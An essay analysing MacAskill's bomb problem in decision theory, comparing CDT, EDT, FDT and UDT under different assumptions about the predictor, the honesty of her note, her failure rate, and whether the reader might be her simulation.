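The two policies are equally good when q is about 10⁻¹⁹, or one in ten billion billion. If q is higher, taking Left is the better policy under UDT.

Even at q = 1%, a policy of taking Right would cost you about $1 on average, vastly more than $10⁻¹⁷. So a UDT agent who isn't sure what the predictor simulated will still take Left when it sees the bomb note. UDT recommends Right only if you are almost completely certain that she left the bomb note out of the simulation, and no reading of MacAskill's few sentences could justify that much confidence.

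### Straight and counterfactual predictors

In 2026, Armstrong returned to the bomb problem and distinguished straight predictors from counterfactual ones. A straight predictor knows what you will do and doesn't visibly change your situation because of it, though she may change it invisibly. The predictor in the ordinary Newcomb's problem is straight, because you can't see whether she has filled box B or left it empty. Armstrong finds nothing mysterious about such a predictor, since it is as though you chose first and she filled the box afterwards to match.

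A counterfactual predictor knows what you would do in a situation that may never arise. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, for example, the predictor leaves box B empty if you would take both boxes on seeing that both are full, so that situation never occurs.

Armstrong argues that a straight predictor can't leave you an informative note about whether there is a bomb. Because you can see the note, she can't add it or change its wording in response to her prediction, so she has to write it before she runs the simulation. She decides whether to plant the bomb only after seeing what the simulation does, so she doesn't know whether there will be a bomb when she writes the note.

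Suppose the predictor writes "I expected you to take Right, so there is a bomb in Left" before she simulates anyone, and leaves the same note for everybody. She then simulates you reading it. If the simulated you takes Right, she plants the bomb and the note comes true. If the simulated you takes Left, she leaves Left empty and the note is false. Agents will therefore nearly always be correct about the note, whether they believe it and take Right or ignore it and take Left.

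As long as Left is closed, this problem is equivalent to the version without a note. EDT, FDT and UDT recommend Left, and CDT recommends whichever box you expect yourself to take. You don't know that there is a bomb in Left, so no theory is recommending that you knowingly take one.

Armstrong's argument is about the note, but it also applies to the open boxes in MacAskill's text. If you can see into Left, a bomb there visibly changes your situation, and a straight predictor isn't allowed to make such a change based on her prediction. So MacAskill's predictor can't be straight, whether you learn about the bomb from the note or by looking.

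A predictor could also run the simulation first and add the note afterwards, which is how she made the without-note prediction above. The note is then informative, because she wrote it after deciding about the bomb. This case isn't a counterexample to Armstrong's argument, because by his definition a predictor who adds something visible after making her prediction isn't a straight predictor. She is a counterfactual predictor, because she predicted what you would do without a note, and the real you always has one.

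It does show that the distinction can't settle the bomb problem by itself. FDT recommends Left if the predictor simulated you with the bomb note and Right if she simulated you with no note, yet both predictors are counterfactual. Armstrong's example of a counterfactual predictor models you seeing the note, then leaves both note and bomb if you would take Right and neither if you would take Left. He compares her to an extortionist who targets only people he expects to pay. That comparison wouldn't work for a predictor who never considered how you would respond to the note.

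(Armstrong states the rule for the bomb backwards in one sentence, where he has the predictor put the bomb in Left if she predicted Left. If that were the rule, anyone inclined to take Left would almost certainly find a bomb there, and FDT would recommend Right along with everyone else. The rest of his discussion uses MacAskill's rule.)

### Looking for a note that will come true

Someone might object that neither a with-note nor a without-note prediction quite fits MacAskill's description. He says the predictor predicted whether you would choose Left or Right, which most naturally means what you would do in your actual situation, including whichever note you are reading. The commenter who complained of circularity seems to have had this kind of prediction in mind.

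She can make such a prediction, at least for some agents. Suppose she always leaves one of the two notes, and the note always reports her real prediction. Before writing it, she simulates you twice, once with each note. She then looks for a note whose prediction would come true if you read it. You might have any of four policies.

| Your policy | On the bomb note ("I expected Right") | On the all-clear note ("I expected Left") | Notes that come true |
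|---|---|---|---|
| Always take Left | Left | Left | All-clear only |
| Always take Right | Right | Right | Bomb only |
| Do what the note says | Right | Left | Both |
| Do the opposite | Left | Right | Neither |

If you take the same box whatever the note says, only one note will come true, and the predictor leaves that one. The prediction and the note depend on each other, but this is not a problem, just as an equation can have x on both sides and still have one solution.

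If you do what the note says, either note will come true. You would pay $100 to avoid the bomb if the predictor left the bomb note, and take Left for free if she left the all-clear note. Accuracy therefore gives her no reason to prefer one note to the other. She needs some further rule for choosing between them, and MacAskill doesn't supply one.

If you do the opposite of whatever the note predicts, neither possible note will come true, even if the predictor knows exactly what you would do on reading each one. She could be right every time if she kept her prediction secret, but not if she told you, because you would then do the opposite. A program that reads the note and picks the other box could do the same.

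So the circularity objection is correct about some agents but not others. If an agent always takes the same box, the predictor can announce exactly one accurate prediction. If the agent does what the note says, either prediction would be accurate, so the description of the case is incomplete. If the agent does the opposite, the description is inconsistent, provided the predictor always announces her prediction and is nearly always right.

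### Which policy is best?

When the note is certainly true, CDT and EDT recommend acting on it. You take Right if there is a bomb in Left, and Left if there isn't. How well this works depends on which note the predictor leaves when either note would come true.

Let r be the probability that she leaves the bomb note for an agent who does what the note says. The expected cost of that policy is r × $100. A policy of always taking Left costs $10⁻¹⁷, as before, because there is a tiny chance that the predictor will mistakenly leave you the bomb note. The two are equal when

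r × 100 = 10⁻¹⁷

r = 10⁻¹⁹.

If the predictor is kind and always leaves the all-clear note when she can, then r is 0. Doing what the note says then costs nothing and never gets you killed, so it is the best of the four policies and UDT recommends it. A UDT agent would therefore take Right on the bomb note, though an agent who followed this policy would never find one. If the predictor tosses a coin, doing what the note says costs $50 on average, and if she prefers the bomb note, it costs $100. In both of these cases, UDT recommends always taking Left.

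MacAskill says that the predictor left the note "helpfully", but he seems to mean only that the note tells you where the bomb is. That one word is weak evidence that she would also choose the cheaper note for you whenever both would come true. If she did, UDT would agree with CDT and EDT.

The next table compares the ways of making the prediction. For the without-note prediction, we assume you would take Left if there were no note.

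| Your policy | With-note prediction | Without-note prediction | Looking for a note that comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take Left | $10⁻¹⁷ | $10⁻¹⁷ | $10⁻¹⁷ |
| Do what the note says | just under $100 | $10⁻²² | $0 to $100, depending on how she chooses |
| Always take Right | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Do the opposite | just over $100 | just over $100 | No accurate note exists |

Always taking Left gives the same result in every column, and so does always taking Right. Nearly all of the disagreement about what the simulated agent saw is a disagreement about how well you do by following the note.

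A with-note prediction is as bad as possible for a note-follower. The predictor considers only what she would do on reading the bomb note, finds that she would take Right, and leaves her a bomb, even though she would also have made an all-clear note come true. A without-note prediction depends instead on what she would do if there were no note. If she would take Left, she nearly always gets the all-clear note.

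CDT and EDT agents would take Left if the predictor told them it was safe, and her prediction would then be correct. They pay $100 because she tests only how they respond to being told there is a bomb. A defender of FDT will say that some predictors work this way, and that an agent should be able to do well against them. A critic can say that the agents who act on the note have made no mistake about their situation, and that they lose money because of the message the predictor chose to test them with.

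### What does the failure rate measure?

MacAskill gives a single failure rate, 1 in a trillion trillion, and doesn't say which agents it covers. If the predictor always announces her prediction, the rate can't cover all of them. An agent who does what the note predicts makes any note come true, so the predictor can't fail, even if she chooses the note at random. She always fails with an agent who does the opposite. The stated rate makes sense only for agents who take the same box whichever note they read.

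Perhaps the failure rate is an average over everyone who might face the problem. If so, people who do the opposite of what they read must be extraordinarily rare. If just one of the roughly eight billion people alive were like this, and the predictor left everyone a note, the predictor's average failure rate would be at least 1 in eight billion, which is more than a hundred trillion times the rate stated in the problem.

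An agent doesn't have to be reliably contrary to cause this trouble. Suppose that, whichever note you read, you have a truly random 1 in 1,000 chance of doing the opposite of what it predicts, so even a perfect simulation can't tell when you will. The predictor's failure rate with you is then at least 1 in 1,000. At that rate, usually taking Left would expose you to the bomb far more often than MacAskill's numbers suggest. His predictor can be as accurate as he stipulates only if agents' choices are almost perfectly regular.

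The predictor could avoid the problem by leaving no note for contrary agents. If Left is closed and there is no note, they have nothing to contradict, and she can predict them like anyone else. But if she leaves a contrary agent a note with probability n, she is wrong about that agent with probability at least n. To keep her failure rate at 10⁻²⁴, she could leave such agents a note no more than once in a trillion trillion times.

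Leaving no note won't help the predictor if the boxes are open, as they are in MacAskill's text, because the contents of Left reveal the prediction just as a note would. An agent who can see into Left can take Left if there is a bomb and Right if there isn't. This would be strange, since she would choose the worse box every time, but the predictor would always be wrong.

With-note prediction avoids all this if the predictor fails only when she is wrong about what you would do on reading the bomb note. Suppose an agent always does the opposite of the prediction in the note. The predictor correctly predicts that this agent would take Left on reading the bomb note, so she leaves the box empty. The real agent then gets the all-clear note and takes Right, but the prediction is still correct because it was only about the bomb note.

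The drawback is that the wording of the all-clear note becomes misleading. "I expected you to take Left" would have to mean "I expected you to take Left if I told you there was a bomb in it", and most people wouldn't read it that way. The bomb note doesn't have this problem, because it describes what the predictor expected you to do after reading it.

We should also distinguish the predictor's failure rate for a given policy from her failure rate among people who find a bomb. If your policy is to take Left on the bomb note, she is wrong about you only once in a trillion trillion times, but whenever you find that note, she has been wrong. UDT's calculations use her failure rate for your policy, before anyone knows which note you will find.

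### Bomb*

Bomb*, the rewritten case in the July 2026 post on commitment theory, settles most of these questions. It has transparent boxes and no note. The predictor, Omega, predicted what you would choose on seeing a bomb in Left, and then followed MacAskill's rule for planting one.

Bomb* also replaces the $100 with a glitter bomb in the Right box, which will cover you and your living room in glitter and take hours to clean up. This doesn't change the structure of the problem. If you would pay $100 to avoid the cleaning, all the figures for with-note prediction stay the same.

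We can now answer Dai's question about what the simulation sees. However Omega made his prediction, it was about someone looking at a bomb. The circularity is gone too, because Omega doesn't need to know what you will actually see before he makes his prediction. He asks the same question about everybody, including people who will find Left empty and never be in the situation he asked about.

Omega also doesn't have to choose between two predictions that would both come true. Agents who would take Right on seeing a bomb get a bomb, even if they would also have taken an empty Left box. A contrary agent can't make Omega wrong by taking Right when Left is empty, since Omega made no prediction about that case. Bomb* gives Omega's failure rate as one in a trillion trillion "in this situation", which fits a prediction about what you do on seeing a bomb. There is also no note whose honesty could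 be in doubt.

In Armstrong's terms, Omega is clearly a counterfactual predictor, and he predicts what you would do in the one situation where FDT and the older theories disagree. FDT recommends taking Left even though you can see the bomb there, and a defender of FDT can't avoid this by saying that the prediction was about someone else.

Bomb* doesn't say that Omega simulated you and treats this detail as unnecessary, but MacAskill was right to include it. For UDT, which compares policies by how well they do on average, it may be enough that Omega's prediction varies with your policy. FDT also requires the prediction to depend on your decision procedure, so an FDT agent would take Right if Omega had based its prediction on something like your nationality.

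It is hard to imagine how anyone could predict a person's response to a bomb, with a failure rate of only 10⁻²⁴, without modelling how she decides. Still, a reader who wants to use Bomb* against FDT should say that Omega modelled her decision. Omega needn't have run a full simulation, as long as his model would have given a different answer if her decision procedure had.

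## How far can the note be trusted?

The calculations so far mostly assume that the bomb note is certainly true. The commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* doubts that a helpful-looking note must be honest. This commenter would ignore the note, go by the predictor's failure rate, and take Left.

Most of this follows if you should ignore the note, because you are then in the version without a note, where EDT, FDT and UDT all recommend Left and CDT permits it. But it is hard to see why you should ignore the note.

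### Does the note tell you anything?

The note carries no information about the bomb only if you would be just as likely to find it when Left is empty as when Left contains a bomb. This could happen if the predictor left the same note for everybody, or if you thought she was exactly as likely to lie as to tell the truth.

Being unsure whether someone is honest doesn't usually put you in that position. Suppose a sign on a gate warns you about a dog. You can't ask the owner, and you know that some people put up these signs without having a dog. The sign is still evidence of a dog, because people with dogs are more likely to put one up.

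MacAskill's wording also counts against the commenter. He states that there is a live bomb in Left before he mentions the predictor or her note. He later describes the note as "explaining" what she had done, which would normally imply that she really had planted the bomb.

The commenter isn't consistent about the note either. In a long follow-up, they say the predictor put the bomb in the box she expected you to leave alone and then told you about it, which they call strong evidence that she is behaving helpfully and a reason to trust her failure rate. But the note helped you only if it was true, so the commenter can't cite it as evidence of her good intentions while rejecting it as evidence of a bomb.

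The same follow-up considers some ways out, such as taking neither box, disarming the bomb, or finding that the trigger doesn't work. MacAskill rules these out by specifying that you must take a box and that the bomb will certainly go off if you take Left. Even if the trigger could fail, and death were as bad as losing $10 million, the bomb would have to fail more than 99,999 times in 100,000 before Left was worth the risk.

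The commenter also says that a decision theory for real agents shouldn't be vulnerable to "mugging of any kind", and mentions counterfactual mugging and Pascal's wager. The worry seems to be that if you pay whenever a stranger makes a frightening enough threat, you will end up paying many people. This is reasonable for threats you have almost no reason to believe. But it is an odd worry for someone who appeals to UDT, because a UDT agent pays in counterfactual mugging.

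When another commenter suggested glass windows in place of the note, the first commenter called that a different problem. If the only worry is that the predictor may be dishonest, glass changes the problem, since you no longer depend on her word. But MacAskill's boxes are already open, so an argument that works only when you can't see into them doesn't answer his objection to FDT.

### Believing the note and taking Left anyway

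The commenter is wrong that UDT also recommends ignoring the note, although a UDT agent and someone who ignores the note may both take Left.

You could take Left because you think the note is worthless, or because you think that notes like this are usually true but that this one is probably false. An updateless agent, by contrast, believes that there is a bomb in Left and takes Left anyway, because doing so is part of the best policy.

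Suppose a machine beside the boxes pays you $10 if you correctly guess whether there is a bomb in Left, and the predictor took no account of your guess. Someone who is about to take Left because they think the note is worthless or probably false will guess that the box is empty. A UDT agent who is sure the note is true will guess that there is a bomb, collect $10, and then take Left and burn.

These people would also act differently if the predictor had predicted what they would do without a note. In that case, as we saw earlier, UDT recommends Right to an agent who finds a bomb note that is certain to be true.

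| Your view of the bomb note | Your guess about Left | Your choice if the prediction was without-note |
|---|---|---|
| It is worthless | Empty | Left |
| It is probably false | Empty | Left |
| It is true, but Left is the best policy | Bomb | Right |

In the comments on MacAskill's post, Demski defends Left without relying on any doubt about the bomb. He argues that the prior should still matter in cases of "posterior certainty", when you already know how things have turned out. The commenter who ignores the note doesn't have to address such cases.

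### If the note is sometimes false

You may think the predictor was probably honest but could have lied or made a mistake in the note. Let m be the probability that the note is false, whichever note it is. Suppose the Left box is closed, so the note is your only direct evidence of what is inside. Suppose also that the predictor made a with-note prediction, with the usual failure rate of 10⁻²⁴.

If you read the bomb note and take Left, one of two very unlikely things must have happened:

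- The predictor wrongly expected Right and planted a bomb, and the note is true. The probability of this is 10⁻²⁴ × (1 − m).
- The predictor rightly expected Left and planted nothing, and the note is false. The probability of this is (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × m.

Bayes' rule tells you to compare them:

P(bomb | bomb note, Left) = 10⁻²⁴(1 − m) / [10⁻²⁴(1 − m) + (1 − 10⁻²⁴)m]

When m is small, this is very close to

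10⁻²⁴ / (10⁻²⁴ + m).

| Chance that a note is false (m) | Chance of a bomb if you take Left | Expected loss from taking Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $10 million |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 1 in 2 | $5 million |
| 10⁻¹⁹ | about 1 in 100,000 | about $100 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁵ | $10⁻⁸ |

Right costs $100, so an EDT agent takes Left once m is above about 10⁻¹⁹, or one false note in ten billion billion. All eight billion people alive, each reading one note every second, would need about 40 years to read ten billion billion notes.

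For an EDT agent, taking Left is evidence that the note is false. The predictor is hardly ever wrong about her, so if she takes Left, the predictor almost certainly predicted that she would and planted no bomb.

The commenter who wanted to ignore the note therefore claimed more than they needed to. If you accept the failure rate without question, the note can be extremely good evidence of a bomb and still not be good enough to act on. To be good enough, it would have to be about 10¹⁹ times as likely to appear when there is a bomb as when there isn't.

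A CDT agent reasons differently, because she uses the same probability of a bomb for both acts. Let s be the chance, before she reads the note, that she would take Right on reading it. Leaving out the predictor's failure rate, which is too small to matter here, her probability of a bomb after reading the note is

s / [s + (1 − s)m].

If one note in a billion is false and she was undecided, so that s was one half, she is almost certain there is a bomb and takes Right. At that rate of false notes, she takes Left only if s was below about 10⁻¹⁴.

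The note also gives a CDT agent evidence about what she will choose. If she initially thought her chance of taking Right was 1 in 100 trillion, reading the bomb note would raise it to about 1 in 100,000, because the predictor knows her well and apparently expected her to take Right. So CDT and EDT, which agree when the note is certainly true, can disagree if there is even a slight chance that it is false.

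The all-clear note becomes dangerous for some agents too. Suppose you would take Right if you read the bomb note. The predictor will almost certainly have planted a bomb, so if you find an all-clear note, either she was wrong about you or the note is false. If one note in a billion is false, the note is almost certainly wrong, and you should pay the $100 even though it says Left is safe. A policy of doing what the note says now costs about $100.01 on average, including an extra cent for the expected cost of dying when the all-clear note is false, while always taking Right costs $100.

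A policy of always taking Left has an expected cost of $10⁻¹⁷, however often the notes are false, because the note doesn't change which box you take. UDT therefore recommends taking Left whether the note is true or false.

A slight chance that the note is false makes more difference to what UDT recommends if the predictor predicted what you would do without a note. Suppose you would take Left with no note. If the bomb note is certainly true, all the theories recommend Right. If more than about one note in 10¹⁹ is false, a bomb note is much more likely to be false than to be a sign that the predictor has failed. EDT, FDT and UDT then all recommend Left, and so does CDT if you know that you would have taken Left with no note.

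### Can you trust your eyes?

Glass boxes don't solve this problem, because people sometimes see things that aren't there. Let m now be the chance that you seem to see a bomb in an empty box. Hallucinations and conjuring tricks are common enough that m is surely far higher than 10⁻¹⁹.

If the predictor simulated you seeing a bomb, and you are certain of her failure rate, then under EDT you should take Left even while you are looking at a bomb. You should conclude that you are probably hallucinating. The commenter who wouldn't discuss glass boxes makes a similar comparison in the follow-up, asking whether your observations are more reliable than the predictor.

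Hardly anyone would reason like this in real life. If you saw a bomb in a box and had heard that a dead woman was never wrong about such things, you would doubt what you had heard about her.

### If the predictor is less reliable than you think

In a comment on MacAskill's post, Wei Dai attributed an unexpected bomb to the predictor's one error in a trillion trillion. Another commenter agreed with Dai that you should take Right, but replied that you are more likely to be misinformed about the predictor.

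It would be very hard to know that the predictor's failure rate is as low as 10⁻²⁴. To establish that from her record, you would need to check something like 10²⁴ predictions, which would take her about four million years to make even if she made one every second about each of eight billion people. You might have some other reason to trust her, such as a proof that her simulation works, but proofs contain errors, and the people who check them miss errors, more often than once in a trillion trillion times.

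Suppose, then, that there is a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor is no better than a coin toss. Otherwise she is as good as MacAskill says. If you take Left, the chance that she expected Right is now about half of one in a million, or 5 × 10⁻⁷. Keep the chance of a false note at one in a billion:

P(bomb | bomb note, Left) ≈ (5 × 10⁻⁷) / (5 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁹) ≈ 99.8%.

EDT and CDT agents both go back to taking Right, and the CDT agent's expectations about her own choice no longer matter. Even if she had been certain that she would take Left, the predictor is now more likely to have mispredicted her choice than the note is to be false.

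UDT still recommends Left, despite the 99.8% chance of a bomb. An agent who always takes Left has about a 5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of meeting a bomb, so that policy costs $5 on average, while always taking Right costs $100. UDT recommends Right only when the chance that the predictor was tossing a coin is above about 1 in 50,000.

| Chance that a note is false | Chance that the predictor is tossing a coin | Chance of a bomb if you take Left | EDT | UDT |
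|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Right | Left |
| 1 in a billion | 0 | 10⁻¹⁵ | Left | Left |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 99.8% | Right | Left |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% | Right | Right |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 222,000 | Left | Left |

At these stakes, Left is the better choice under EDT only if the note is about 100,000 times as likely to be wrong as the predictor. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor is tossing a coin, about one note in 21 would have to be false for Left to be better.

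EDT's answer therefore depends on which part of the story you doubt first. MacAskill gives a failure rate for the predictor but none for the note. If you accept the predictor's failure rate and doubt the note even slightly, EDT recommends Left. But if you think the predictor may have lied in her note, you should also question her failure rate, because MacAskill doesn't say who told you about it.

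A commenter under *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that an agent who isn't sure how the case works should almost always take Right, since even a little uncertainty makes Left too dangerous. This doesn't hold for every kind of doubt, because doubting only the note makes Left look safer to an EDT agent. The argument is more plausible for doubt about the predictor. Someone who heard this story in real life could easily think there was more than a 1 in 50,000 chance that it exaggerated the predictor's powers, and then even UDT would tell her to take Right.

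### A model with eight policies

The same commenter offers a more general model, in which the agent might find the bomb note, the all-clear note or no note. She can take Left or Right in each case, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. A note appears with probability pN, and a note that appears is true with probability pT. Neither probability depends on what the predictor expected. The predictor predicts what the agent will actually do after she finds a note or finds none, and its failure rate is below 10⁻²⁴.

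The commenter then considers a contrary agent, who takes Left if there is no note and otherwise does the opposite of what the note predicts. Every true note makes the predictor wrong about her, so the commenter concludes that

pN × pT < 10⁻²⁴.

If this is right, a predictor as good as MacAskill's can almost never leave anyone a true note, and his description of the case contradicts itself.

The conclusion follows only if the failure rate applies to all eight policies, and MacAskill doesn't say that it does. If the rate applies only to agents who take the same box whatever they find, both pN and pT can be 1. The limit also disappears if the predictor made a with-note prediction.

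If the failure rate did have to hold for every policy, it would rule out false notes as well. Suppose an agent does whatever the note predicts. If she finds a false bomb note, the predictor expected her to take Left, but she takes Right. Every false note therefore makes the predictor wrong about this agent, just as every true note makes the predictor wrong about an agent who does the opposite of what the note predicts. To be accurate about both agents, the predictor would have to leave almost no notes, true or false.

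The commenter accepts that notes must be extremely rare and asks which policy FDT would recommend. That depends on how reliable the notes are. If death is as bad as losing $10 million, the recommendation changes at 99.999% reliability, because $100 is a hundred-thousandth of $10 million.

| How often notes are true | No note | All-clear note | Bomb note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly less than 99.999% | Left | Right | Right |
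| At least 99.999% | Left | Left | Right |

In the top row, the agent pays $100 even after the all-clear note because she can't be sure enough that it is true. This treats the note as her only evidence. But there is nearly always no note, and she takes Left when there is none, so the predictor will almost certainly have expected Left and planted no bomb. A mostly reliable all-clear note should make her even more confident that the box is empty.

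The caution would make sense if the predictor were much less accurate in the rare cases where a note appears, which the model allows. If a note appears in only one in a trillion trillion cases, the predictor could be wrong in every one of them and still have an overall failure rate of about 10⁻²⁴. An agent who found a note would then have no reason to rely on the predictor's record.

If the failure rate holds in those cases, the agent should take Left when she finds an all-clear note. She should also take Left when she finds a bomb note, unless fewer than about one note in 10¹⁹ is false. The commenter's threshold of 99.999% would be far too low.

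A comment in the same thread claims that once notes are possible, FDT recommends Right under almost all assumptions about when they appear and how often they are true. The comment doesn't explain how to count assumptions. Under one important set of them, where the predictor made a with-note prediction and is as accurate as MacAskill says, FDT recommends Left however often the notes are false.

The model shows that FDT's recommendation can depend on when notes appear, how often they are true, and what the predictor was predicting. MacAskill's text doesn't settle any of these.

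### Can you be certain that there is a bomb?

MacAskill avoids most of these doubts by stipulating that you are certain what will happen whichever box you take. He adds this to show that FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs. The stipulation rules out a lying predictor, a slip of the pen, a hallucination and a faulty bomb. In the formula above, it sets m to 0, so the chance of a bomb is 1 however accurate the predictor is, provided that she can make mistakes at all.

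MacAskill expects the objection that a good Bayesian would never give a probability of 1 to a claim about the world. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence could lower that probability. He replies that whether this is right depends on what you count as evidence, since you give a probability of 1 to anything in your evidence.

This is true, but it matters what the evidence is. If you have learned that a note announces a bomb, you can be certain of that without being certain that there is a bomb. You can be certain of the bomb only if your evidence includes "there is a bomb in Left". Your evidence more plausibly includes this if you are looking at a bomb than if you have only read about one, so the open boxes support MacAskill's reply better than the note does.

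The July 2026 post on commitment theory takes a simpler view, that the bomb problem is hypothetical and so the agent has whatever beliefs the problem gives her. According to a footnote, anyone who met such an unlikely situation in real life should rethink all their assumptions and seriously wonder whether they had gone crazy. In the post's version of the story, the agent briefly wonders whether it is all a prank, then remembers that Omega doesn't lie.

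This is a reasonable rule for thought experiments, but readers may find it hard to follow. Someone who says she would take Right may be relying on a doubt about the predictor that the problem rules out, and someone who says she would take Left may not really believe there is a bomb. It is hard to tell from their answers alone how much either is responding to the case as MacAskill states it.

MacAskill's second reply to the protest is that he could use a similar principle that requires only near certainty, though he doesn't write one out. Such a principle would have to take account of the stakes, because you can be nearly certain that your house won't burn down this year and still be right to insure it. The stakes in the bomb problem favour him, because taking Right wastes only $100 if you are wrong about the bomb.

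The predictor's tiny failure rate makes the note harder to trust. If you are an EDT agent considering Left, you can be 99.9% sure of a bomb only if notes are false less than about once in 10²⁷ times. The case would be easier to believe with a worse predictor. Suppose she is wrong once in a million times and her notes are false once in a billion times. If you read the bomb note and take Left, the chance of a bomb is about 99.9%, so EDT and CDT agents both pay the $100. A policy of taking Left still costs only $10 on average, so a UDT agent takes Left and has about one chance in a thousand of surviving.

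## Could the reader of the note be the simulation?

You can believe every word of the bomb note and still doubt that taking Left will kill you. If the predictor simulated you reading the note, the simulated reader was in no danger from a real bomb, and you may be unable to tell whether you are that reader. The LessWrong user Heighn defends taking Left on these grounds in the August 2025 post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*. MacAskill wrote that FDT tells you to take Left "in the full knowledge" that you will burn to death. Heighn agrees that FDT recommends Left but denies that you would know you will burn to death.

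### Identical Rooms

Heighn starts from a case called Identical Rooms. Omega tosses a fair coin and puts you to sleep in one of two identical white rooms, depending on how it lands. You wake up with no memory of the toss, and he offers you a box. If the coin landed heads, the box contains $10,000, which you can keep. If it landed tails, taking the box means paying a $100 fine. You should take it, because on average you gain

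½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

Heighn then asks whether you should take the box if the coin landed tails, and says that this question makes no sense, since you can't know how it landed. That is a little too strong, because the question does have an answer, which is no, even though you can't act on it. According to Heighn, MacAskill makes the same mistake when he asks what you should do given that Left will kill you. The simulated you sees what you see and can't tell that she is simulated. If she takes Left, the predictor leaves the box empty, so nobody burns and you save $100.

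Heighn modelled the case on a version of counterfactual mugging with heads and tails swapped from the earlier one. Omega asks for $100 if the coin lands tails and may pay $10,000 if it lands heads. Suppose Omega predicts your choice by simulating you, and tells the simulated you too that the coin landed tails. Then one version of you hears "tails" whichever way the coin lands, the real you if it lands tails and the simulated you if it lands heads. Hearing "tails" therefore leaves its probability at one half, and agreeing to pay is worth $4,950 on average, the same as taking the box. Dai's algorithm also pays, but it doesn't need to suppose that the coin may really have landed heads.

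The bomb problem differs from both cases, because no coin fixes your chance of being the real person. It also has very different stakes. Suppose the box in Identical Rooms saved you $100 on heads and burned you to death on tails. With death as bad as losing $10 million, taking it would be worth

½ × $100 − ½ × $10,000,000 = −$4,999,950,

and you should leave it alone. So a 50% chance of being the simulation is nowhere near enough to justify taking Left.

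### The argument in Newcomb's problem

The idea that you might be the predictor's simulation is much older than the bomb problem. In November 2005, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used it in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* to defend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem without assuming that your choice affects the past. If you are the simulation, you choose before the predictor fills the box, and your choice helps cause what she does.

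Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out what this does to CDT. Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the simulation and the real person. If you are the simulation, one-boxing gets the real person $1,000,000 more. If you are the real person, it gets you $1,000 less. The expected advantage of one-boxing is

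½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500,

so even a CDT agent takes one box.

This argument assumes that even a simulated you wants to maximize what the real you earns, as Aaronson says in a reply to a commenter. An agent who cares only about herself has no such goal. If she is the simulation, the money never reaches her, so she is indifferent between the options. If she is real, two-boxing gets her $1,000 more. If she considers the two equally likely, two-boxing is better by $500 on average, so CDT still recommends it.

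### One simulation and one person

Now take the bomb problem, with one simulated reader of the bomb note and one real person. As before, the predictor's failure rate is 10⁻²⁴. The simulation ends as soon as the simulated reader has chosen, so she never feels any fire. (If it ran on and she did feel it, a selfish agent would have a reason to avoid Left whichever of the two she was.)

Suppose first that you expect to take Right. The simulated you will then take Right too, and the real you will almost certainly get the bomb note. The simulated you and the real you both read it, and you are equally likely to be either.

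If you care about the real person, taking Left gives you a one-half chance of saving her $100 and a one-half chance of burning her to death. The expected cost is $5 million, compared with $100 for taking Right. If you care only about yourself, Left still has an expected cost of $5 million, while Right's is $50, because you pay the $100 only if you are real. A CDT agent takes Right in both cases.

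Suppose instead that you expect to take Left. The simulated you will also take Left, so the real you will almost never find a bomb note. The predictor always shows the simulated you a bomb note, so if you are reading one, you are almost certainly the simulation. Your chance of being the real person is about 10⁻²⁴.

| You expect to take | Chance that you are real | Cost if you care about the real person | Cost if you care only about yourself |
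|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 in 2 | Left $5 million, Right $100 | Left $5 million, Right $50 |
| Left | about 10⁻²⁴ | Left about $10⁻¹⁷, Right almost $10 million | Left about $10⁻¹⁷, Right about $10⁻²² |

The two kinds of agent should choose differently only in the bottom row. In that row, an agent who cares about the real person should stick with Left. If she is the simulation and switches to Right, the predictor will plant a bomb, and the real person, whom she expects to take Left, will set it off. A selfish agent should switch to Right, even though she is almost certain that her choice makes no difference to her, because Right saves her life in the one case in a trillion trillion where she is real.

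These causal calculations hold fixed what the other reader does. An EDT agent instead treats taking Left as evidence that she is the simulation, so she expects Left to cost about $10⁻¹⁷ even if she is entirely selfish. She therefore takes Left, whereas she took Right when the note was certainly true and she had no doubt about who she was. The simulated reader's note works like the false notes considered earlier, since it describes a bomb that nobody has planted.

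So the case for Left depends on letting your chance of being real change with what you would do. If you fix that chance at one half, as in Identical Rooms, Right is the better choice under both CDT and EDT.

Philosophers disagree about how to calculate such chances, but the disagreement matters little here. Cooper and colleagues illustrate it with a predictor in Newcomb's problem who is 75% accurate. She tosses a coin. On heads she decides at random whether to fill the box, and on tails she simulates you and bases her decision on what the simulation does. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at one half and divide it between the two people who exist on tails, so your chance of being the simulation is 1 in 4. "Thirders" count the people you might be, weighted by how likely each is to exist, so your chance is 1 in 3. One-boxing is the better choice either way. In the bomb problem, your chance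 of being real is one half under both rules if you would take Right. If you would take Left, thirders put it at about 10⁻²⁴ and halfers at half of that.

Adding simulations doesn't help the defender of Left either. Suppose you expect to take Right, and the predictor runs 100,000 simulations and bases her prediction on one picked at random. Your chance of being real falls to about 1 in 100,000, but so does your chance of being the simulation she picks. Taking Left is therefore still as likely to burn someone to death as to save someone $100.

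### Permission to take Left

Both Left and Right are stable for a CDT agent who cares about the real person because, according to the table, she has no reason to switch from whichever she expects to take. Cooper and colleagues call such a policy ratifiable, and they ask whether the policy an agent would choose in advance is always ratifiable. They cite a 1997 result by Piccione and Rubinstein that it is, provided that the agent is a thirder and that everything depending on her policy is an exact copy of her. The result covers a predictor who runs a simulation.

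But worse policies can be ratifiable too. In one of the paper's examples, a prisoner's dilemma between twins, three policies are ratifiable. The best of them is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, and another, cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, is the worst policy available. In the bomb problem, a mixture very close to choosing each box half the time is also ratifiable. If you choose each box about half the time, and the simulated you chooses independently, there is roughly a 1 in 4 chance that she takes Right and you then take Left. This costs about $2.5 million on average, which is as bad as any policy can be.

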